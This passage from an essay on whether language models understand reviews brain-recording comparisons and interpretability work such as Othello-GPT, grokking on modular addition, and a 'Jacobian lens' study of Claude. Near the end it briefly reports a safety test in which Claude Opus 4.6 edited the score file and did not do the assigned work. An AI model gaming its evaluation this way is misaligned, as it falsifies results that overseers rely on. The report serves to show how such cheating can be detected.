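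The details of the study justify even more caution. Camminga describes the machine as a language model, but word2vec's output is a table with one fixed list of numbers per word. It can't hold a conversation, and few people would say it understands what a banana is. The babies' EEG also contained information about the sounds of the words, and Saha thinks some of this information was probably related to the success in predicting meanings. Predictions were better than chance almost as soon as a word began, when a baby could have heard only a little of it. If the same words occurred in the training and test data, a regression could have learned to produce the right numbers from the brain's response to the sound of "banana", whether or not the baby knew what a banana was.

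*Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (2024), a much larger study, used language models' word representations to identify words from people's EEG and from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields produced by the brain's electrical activity. Decoding individual words sometimes worked remarkably well, but the resulting sentences often had no clear meaning.

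### Sentence length as a rival explanation

Schrimpf and colleagues' results depended partly on how they divided their data. They randomly assigned items to training and test sets, so the regression could learn from the sentences just before and after the one it had to predict. Neighbouring sentences tend to produce similar recordings whatever they mean, just as neighbouring trials do when a patient's EEG drifts.

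To measure this effect, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contained only information about which items were close together in time, and no language. With the random division, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better. When they held back whole passages or stories instead, its score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's fell but stayed above zero. However, among models that take context into account, those better at predicting the next word no longer predicted brain activity significantly better.

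Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, had already asked what GPT-2 XL was still picking up under the stricter division. They analysed two experiments in which people read short passages in a scanner, and compared GPT-2 XL with some very simple features:

| What the regression used | Variation predicted, first experiment | Variation predicted, second experiment |
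|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Length, position and fixed word meanings | 2.5% | 4.0% |

These percentages are so low partly because they are shares of all the variation in the recordings, including noise. In the second experiment, the simple features did better than GPT-2 XL. A list of sentence lengths understands nothing, so a good score is possible without understanding.

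Hadidi and colleagues later found that simple features accounted for over 80% of what GPT-2 XL could predict in each of Schrimpf's three datasets. In the passages, these features were position, the rate at which words arrived and GloVe's word meanings. In the other two, position and word rate were enough. They also accounted for nearly everything that an untrained GPT-2 XL could predict. Feghhi and colleagues explain that an untrained network can contain such information because adding up the numbers it produces for each word gives a larger total for a longer sentence.

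This is strong evidence against Schrimpf and colleagues' interpretation of these datasets, but it doesn't refute the whole line of research. The datasets are small, with ten, five and five people. Position can also be related to meaning. In one dataset, activity rises from word to word as people build up the meaning of a sentence, so subtracting everything that position predicts may also remove activity that reflects understanding. *Open reviews* (2025), commenting on an earlier version of the paper, agrees that the random division was a mistake but notes that most laboratories avoid it. It adds that other researchers, using samples of about 100 people, have found a link between how well models predict the next word and how well they predict brain activity. Hadidi and colleagues found the mistake in only one of 28 studies that used other datasets.

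### Larger models and a shared order

If a match with the brain were a sign of understanding, we might expect more capable models to match better. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues tested this in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025), using 22 models and MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. Eight of the models, called Pythia, differ in size but not in training data. Among these, the match improved from the smallest, with 14 million parameters, to the largest, with 12 billion, but the gains tapered off.

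Raugel and colleagues mainly measured how long after the start of a word each model layer best matched brain activity. Deeper layers matched later activity, with an average correlation of 0.99 between depth and time across nine models. Untrained models didn't show this pattern. Giving a model more of the preceding text strengthened the pattern, though the improvement slowed considerably after about 50 words. The pattern appeared for both predictable and surprising words, so predictability alone doesn't explain it. Raugel and colleagues conclude that models and brains share a "computational path" as well as similar representations.

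A correlation of 0.99 means that the layers peaked in a very consistent order, not that they predicted brain activity almost perfectly. A shared order also may not require shared computations. Any system has to identify a word before it can relate it to what came earlier. If early layers mostly contain information about the word itself and deeper layers contain more about its context, they could match successive stages in the brain while doing quite different calculations.

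Yang and colleagues found less evidence of a common path in functional MRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Language models predicted activity in similar brain regions in all three languages, which suggests that the match isn't peculiar to English. But models that take context into account didn't consistently predict activity better than models that give each word a fixed meaning, and deeper layers didn't systematically match regions that do more advanced processing. Differences in surprisal between layers didn't explain which layers matched the brain best either. Yang and colleagues think that the match mostly reflects information, such as word meanings, that stays stable from one layer to the next.

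The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. Each functional MRI measurement in Yang's data took two seconds, so the rapid sequence that Raugel and colleagues found would be hard to see there. Neither study included the most capable systems. The method requires recording a model's internal activity, which outside researchers generally can't do for commercial systems such as GPT-6 Astra. So the evidence supports the view that larger models match the brain better, up to a point, but we can't tell from it whether the large recent gains in ability have brought models any closer to the brain.

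### What a match supports

Two systems that receive the same story will contain some of the same information about it, even if they process it differently. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about reasoning in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*. Other researchers had found that AI models write longer chains of reasoning on problems that take people longer to solve. But harder problems could slow both down for different reasons, so the correlation doesn't show that models and people reason alike.

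Defenders of brain comparisons can reply that researchers are able to test for rival explanations. If a model still predicts brain activity after researchers control for sound, timing, position and fixed word meanings, the remaining match probably reflects information about how the words fit together. A brain or a model must combine the words somehow to get this information, so a match that survives good controls would be evidence that the two have something in common beyond the story itself.

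Jia's study uses a demanding version of such controls, comparing each result from a real model with the best result from several substitutes, such as random numbers with similar timing or the same model reading the text in the wrong order. Only 67 of 432 results, about 16%, passed the test for a genuine advantage. The study is a single-author preprint using small models, and many of the 432 results come from the same people, so 16% is not an estimate of how often models resemble brains. But the results suggest that trained models sometimes contribute something the substitutes lack.

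Jia also distinguishes several claims that researchers might make when a language model successfully predicts brain recordings. The weakest is that the model contains information useful for predicting the brain. A stronger claim is that the trained model predicts better than well-matched substitutes. A still stronger claim is that the model and the brain share a computation, which requires evidence that the match depends on that particular computation. Jia found support for the first claim and scattered support for the second, but not enough for the third.

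The defenders' best evidence may come from *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), in which Merlin and Toneva deliberately changed how well models matched brain activity. They further trained three small language models to predict brain activity badly while remaining about as good at predicting text. For comparison, they gave copies of the models the same training with the brain images in the wrong order. The models trained to match the brain badly generally did worse on more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and other aspects of language. Training models to match the brain better had the opposite effect.

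This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the training caused the change and the control makes it unlikely that extra training alone was responsible. The result shows that information useful for predicting brain activity is also useful for these language tests. But the tests use small classifiers to read linguistic information from a model's internal activity, and removing information about grammar or meaning from that activity would make both the brain predictions and the classifiers worse. The result therefore fits equally well with the idea that models and brains share information about language and the idea that they process language in the same way.

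On a model-based account of understanding, shared information could still matter. If a language model's activity contained the relationships between people and events in a story, and the same relationships helped to predict a reader's brain activity, that would be some evidence that the model had the right kind of internal representation. It would not show whether the model used that representation to answer questions. A regression can find information that the model doesn't use, so researchers would have to change the model's activity to find out whether its answers depend on that information.

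A poor match is even harder to interpret. Suppose two people multiply 23 by 47. One adds 23 × 40 = 920 and 23 × 7 = 161. The other notices that the numbers are 12 below and 12 above 35, and subtracts 12² = 144 from 35² = 1,225. Both get 1,081 and both understand multiplication, but they share no intermediate steps. A machine might likewise understand a story through a process that no human brain uses.

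A mismatch can still suggest where to look for gaps in a model's understanding. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* examined the parts of stories where GPT-2 XL predicted brain activity badly. Many of them involved social and emotional situations or common sense about physical objects, and further training on those subjects improved the match. These are plausible weaknesses for a model from 2019, but an examiner would have to ask the model about such passages to find out whether it failed to understand them.

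## Looking for understanding inside the model

Engineers can record and change every number in a language model. This lets them run it twice on the same sentence from the same starting state, change a few numbers partway through the second run, and compare the results. Nobody can do this with a human reader, because the first reading affects the second.

Researchers who use this access to work out how models produce their answers call their field mechanistic interpretability. It offers the evidence that a model-based account of understanding needs, because it can show what representation or process produced an answer. The work is difficult because a layer's activity is a list of thousands of numbers, with no labels to show which of them relate to bridges or arithmetic.

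### Finding information and finding out whether the model uses it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a model's internal activity. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where each x is one of the model's numbers, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. A positive score means "present". If the activity is 2, −1 and 3, the weights are 0.5, 1 and 0.2, and b is −0.3, the score is 1 − 1 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the probe's answer is yes. If the probe is also right about inputs it wasn't trained on, the activity contains information that goes with the label.

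Researchers need to choose the examples carefully, because if every positive example mentions a politician and every negative one is about cooking, the probe may have learned to detect politics in general. Like the regressions in brain comparisons, a probe may also find information that the model never uses. Researchers check this with a causal intervention, in which they change the model's activity and see whether the output changes as they predicted.

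An early test case for both methods was Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2023. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) recount its history in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The network learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Players place discs to trap the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

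Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity. Linear probes made many mistakes, while more powerful ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. The low error rates were ambiguous evidence that the network represented the board, because the moves determine the board and a powerful probe might have been computing part of the board state itself. The researchers therefore altered the activity so that it represented a black disc as white. The network then proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board, which is good evidence that it had been using the representation.

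A team led by Neel Nanda later strengthened this result by finding that linear probes worked almost perfectly if they were trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". But the same team noticed that the network seemed to rely less on its model of the board near the end of a game. Others found that it also used many local rules, such as one that updates particular squares only when someone plays A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. The network had a partial model of the board and a collection of shortcuts, which fits Vafa and colleagues' finding that Othello models often reconstruct the board wrongly while getting the legal moves right.

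### From a table to a rule

Researchers have a much more complete explanation of a network that does modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on sums that wrap around at 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, and subtracting 113 leaves 13. They kept some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums out of the training data.

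The network soon got every training sum right but still got most of the unseen sums wrong, as if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late, sudden improvement grokking. Here it happened only when the training also penalised large weights, which works against storing many separate answers.

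By then the network was using a general method, which works roughly like this:

1. It places each number on a circle. The number a becomes the angle A = 360° × k × a / 113, where k determines how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. With k = 1, 55 is at 175.2° and 71 is at 226.2°.
2. It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which give the point's horizontal and vertical position.
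3. It combines the two angles by multiplying and adding these values, using two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

4. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(A + B − C), where C is the angle for c. The score is highest when c is at the same point on the circle as the sum.

In the example, the angles add up to 401.4°, which is the same point on the circle as 41.4°, the angle for 13. Going all the way round the circle is equivalent to subtracting 113, so the network doesn't need a separate step for the subtraction.

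A single circle isn't precise enough. With k = 1, the score for 13 is 1 and the score for 14 is 0.998. The network therefore does the same calculation on several circles with different values of k and adds the scores. With three circles, chosen here for illustration, some of the scores would be:

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
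| 14 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.61 | 1.38 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 2.86 |
| 69 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Only 13 gets the full score on every circle. A fourth circle with k = 20 would give 16 a score of −0.98 and put its total far below 13's, and the network used five circles in all.

Nanda and colleagues found the waves in the network's weights and activity, then tested their explanation by ablation, which means switching off parts of the network. At various points in training, they switched off the parts that carried out the general method, to see how well the network did from memory alone. They also switched off everything else, to see how well the general method did by itself. These tests showed that training had three phases. The network first memorised the training sums, then built up the general method alongside the memorised answers, and finally lost those answers because of the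 penalty on large weights.

The network's scores on unseen sums jumped only in the last phase. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the general method had formed earlier, but the memorised answers had interfered with it. A test just before the jump would have shown a network that could solve its training sums and few others, although most of the mechanism for solving the others was already there.

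The same network was first a real case of LOOK-UP and later of EQUATION. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode would agree about the early stage, when it had only a table, and about the final stage, when the rule determined its answers. They might disagree about the period in between. Dr Decode could say that the network already had the right process, but this position is uncomfortable because the rule still rarely determined the answer, as with someone who has the law of gravitation in mind but often misapplies it.

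The explanation covers one small network and can't be assumed to hold for others. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats the circles as well established in networks trained on this task, and studies how they emerge from random starting weights in an even simpler network. But according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums. Two networks with perfect scores may therefore need separate explanations.

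### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models can understand things in three ways. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and they distinguish the three forms by what the model connects.

| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | A pattern of activity for the Golden Gate Bridge |
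| Factual, which they call "state-of-the-world" | Things and the facts about them | Othello-GPT's board |
| Principled | Many facts, through one rule | Modular addition on circles |

The bridge example comes from a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Models store more concepts than they have units, so each unit helps represent many concepts. To separate these concepts, the researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the model's activity using a much larger set of units, only a few of which could be active at once. Many of the new units corresponded to recognisable concepts.

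One unit responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and its strongest responses came only when the bridge was present. The researchers therefore checked both its sensitivity and its specificity. When they fixed the unit at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge. This shows that the unit affects what the model says, though such an extreme setting reveals little about how the model uses the concept in ordinary conversation.

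The factual kind is the least convincing of the three in its simplest form. Beckmann and Queloz describe how a layer can turn the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge into one that includes "in San Francisco", with the link stored in the layer's weights. LOOK-UP also stores links, between times and distances, and we doubt that it understands because it does nothing more. Beckmann and Queloz can answer that the model links concepts, so it can retrieve the fact however the question is phrased, whereas LOOK-UP works only when the input exactly matches an entry. That improves on a table, but a person who could only recite facts about bridges, in any wording, would still not understand bridges very well. Othello-GPT is a better example because it updates its board as each move changes several squares together.

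The test for principled understanding in large models is whether they contain anything like the circles. Beckmann and Queloz cite several studies in which language models doing ordinary addition also used repeating waves. They also cite mechanisms in Claude models for planning the rhymes in a poem and for working out when a line of text is about to reach its maximum width. They add that these methods are "crystallized", meaning fixed during training, and that language models have a harder time discovering a new rule while working on a problem. GPT-6 Astra's success at games without instructions suggests that this limitation has become much weaker, though we can't tell from a high score what kind of mechanism produced it.

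### Several routes to one answer

Beckmann and Queloz also describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which a model works on one task by several routes at once. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one route estimates that the answer is around 92. Others compute that it ends in 5, or in 95. The model combines these results and answers 95.

The routes can differ greatly in quality. In one study of logical arguments, researchers found a mechanism that correctly followed an argument's form, but other mechanisms that responded to its content often overrode it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument that went from apples to vegetation to institutions than one that went from apples to edible fruits to fruits. Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary in expertise and mostly work alone.

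There is some evidence that researchers can separate reasoning from recall inside a model. Merullo and colleagues (2025) looked for weights that matter for many inputs and weights that matter for only a few. Removing the second group made a model worse at reciting texts and answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical reasoning.

If a model solves a problem in several ways, "Does it understand?" may have no single answer. A person who has memorised that 7 × 8 = 56 can still understand multiplication, as long as she can work out the answer when her memory fails or misleads her. Similarly, a correct method inside a model is good evidence of understanding if it determines the answer in unfamiliar cases, but much weaker evidence if other methods regularly override it.

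By this standard, the model in the logic study had a poor grasp of validity, even though it contained a mechanism for it. The addition example is harder to judge. None of the routes is a full method of addition, but the approximate size and the last digit are both real properties of the sum, and together they determine it. People also use these two properties to check sums, so an account of understanding that required a single procedure would exclude a good deal of human arithmetic.

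Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can override their shortcuts and look for fewer, more general principles. They see little sign of central control in language models. A more recent study suggests that some of the routes may be more closely related than the comparison with a committee implies.

### A workspace inside Claude

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for something like the workspace of global workspace theory, in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes. They began with the fact that people can usually report what they are conscious of, and searched for activity that a model is ready to put into words:

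1. Make a tiny change to the activity in one layer and measure how much the activity in the final layer changes, both at the current word and at later ones.
2. Average these effects over a thousand texts. The result is a grid of numbers, J, that converts activity in that layer into its typical effect on the final layer.
3. For each word in the model's vocabulary, calculate

score = u · (J × h)

where h is the layer's activity and u is the list of weights that the model itself uses to decide whether to produce that word.

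The highest-scoring words are those that the activity generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a grid like J. Averaging separates a general tendency to use a word from whatever happens to come next in one text.

For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens picked out "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. They then exchanged the activity for one word with the activity for another and left everything else unchanged:

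| Task | Exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Think of a sport, then name it | Soccer for rugby | The model names rugby |
| Legs of the animal that spins webs | Spider for ant | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
| Capital, language and continent of France | France for China | The answers are right for China |
| Name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish for French | Victor Hugo replaces García Márquez |
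| Continue the same Spanish passage | Spanish for French | The model still writes fluent Spanish |

The last two rows show why probes need interventions to back them up. The lens picked out "Spanish" during both tasks, but only answering the question about authors depended on it. The model must have tracked the language in another way when it continued the text.

Gurnee and colleagues measured this difference in questions that require an unstated step, such as thinking of a spider. They built a probe for that step without using the lens, then divided what the probe detected into a part the lens could express in words and a remainder. The first part made up only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the entire remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the first part. Most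 of what the probe detected therefore contributed little to this kind of reasoning.

They also switched off the ten strongest words at each point in the text. In the most severe version, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Accuracy on mathematical problems fell much less if the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

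Gurnee and colleagues claim that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report, hold in mind on request and use for many purposes, and that much more of its processing works without them. They don't claim to have found everything the theory attributes to the brain. They found no clearly separate specialised processors, and information moves through the model's layers in one direction instead of circulating as it does between brain regions. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. *J-Space*, an outside commentary that reproduces a small example on an openly available model, concludes that the results demonstrate neither experience nor its absence.

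The signature they looked for is therefore a functional one taken from a theory of the brain, not a voltage or a brain region. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* names Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache among the neuroscientists who developed the version of the theory that inspired much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report that the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions, while they discussed it with one of its authors.

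Global workspace theory came from the study of brains, but the experimental results don't depend on a likeness between brains and computers, although calling the representations a workspace does. The theory suggested what to look for, and the interventions showed what the representations do in the model. Even if the theory turned out to be wrong about people, exchanging "spider" for "ant" would still change the answer from 8 to 6.

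The experiment with France is the most relevant to understanding because it suggests that one representation can serve several kinds of question. We would not expect this behaviour from a system that stored a separate answer for each sentence. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange produced the predicted answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best with countries and poorly with numbers.

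The lens can also help with the problem of cheating. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that recorded the score. As the model typed the false numbers, the lens picked out the word "manipulation".

### What inspection can miss

An intervention shows that a model can use some information, but it may push the model into a state that would never arise naturally, as in the bridge example. Gurnee and colleagues reduced this risk by swapping one familiar concept for another and comparing the result with control changes. Their test with the Spanish passage is especially persuasive because the same swap changed some answers but not others. A change that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to be so selective.

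Explanations also cover only part of what a model does. The lens works with single words or pieces of words, so it can easily miss a concept that takes a phrase to express. Failing to find a mechanism is therefore weak evidence that it isn't there, much as a missing brain response is weak evidence that a patient doesn't understand. Sparse autoencoders can also find apparent concepts that are only statistical artefacts.

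However, an explanation doesn't have to cover everything. We can establish that the answer about legs depends on "spider" without knowing how the model handles commas. The more serious gap for the study of understanding is that the lens only produces a list. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it can pick out "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. The list might be the same for "the waitress served the customer" and "the customer served the waitress". The N400 had a similar weakness. Researchers can partly fill this gap in the lens's results with interventions that test particular relationships, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board.

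Even a complete explanation of a network wouldn't settle which internal properties count as understanding, a question Chen and colleagues put to anyone who takes a model-based view. Nothing in the weights marks one circuit as understanding and another as memory. Most people would count the circles as understanding, rather than the memorised sums, because the circles give correct answers to new sums. If an equally neat mechanism had given wrong answers, nobody would have called it an example of understanding addition. Interpreting internal evidence therefore depends on behaviour.

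Internal evidence is still useful. With modular addition, researchers could check the mechanism against the right answer to every possible sum. Nobody can do that with law or medicine, where the number of possible questions is unlimited, but knowing a mechanism can help an examiner decide what to test next. If she knows that a model has one mechanism that follows the form of an argument and another that reacts to its content, she can predict that it will tend to reject valid arguments with absurd premises, and include some in the exam.
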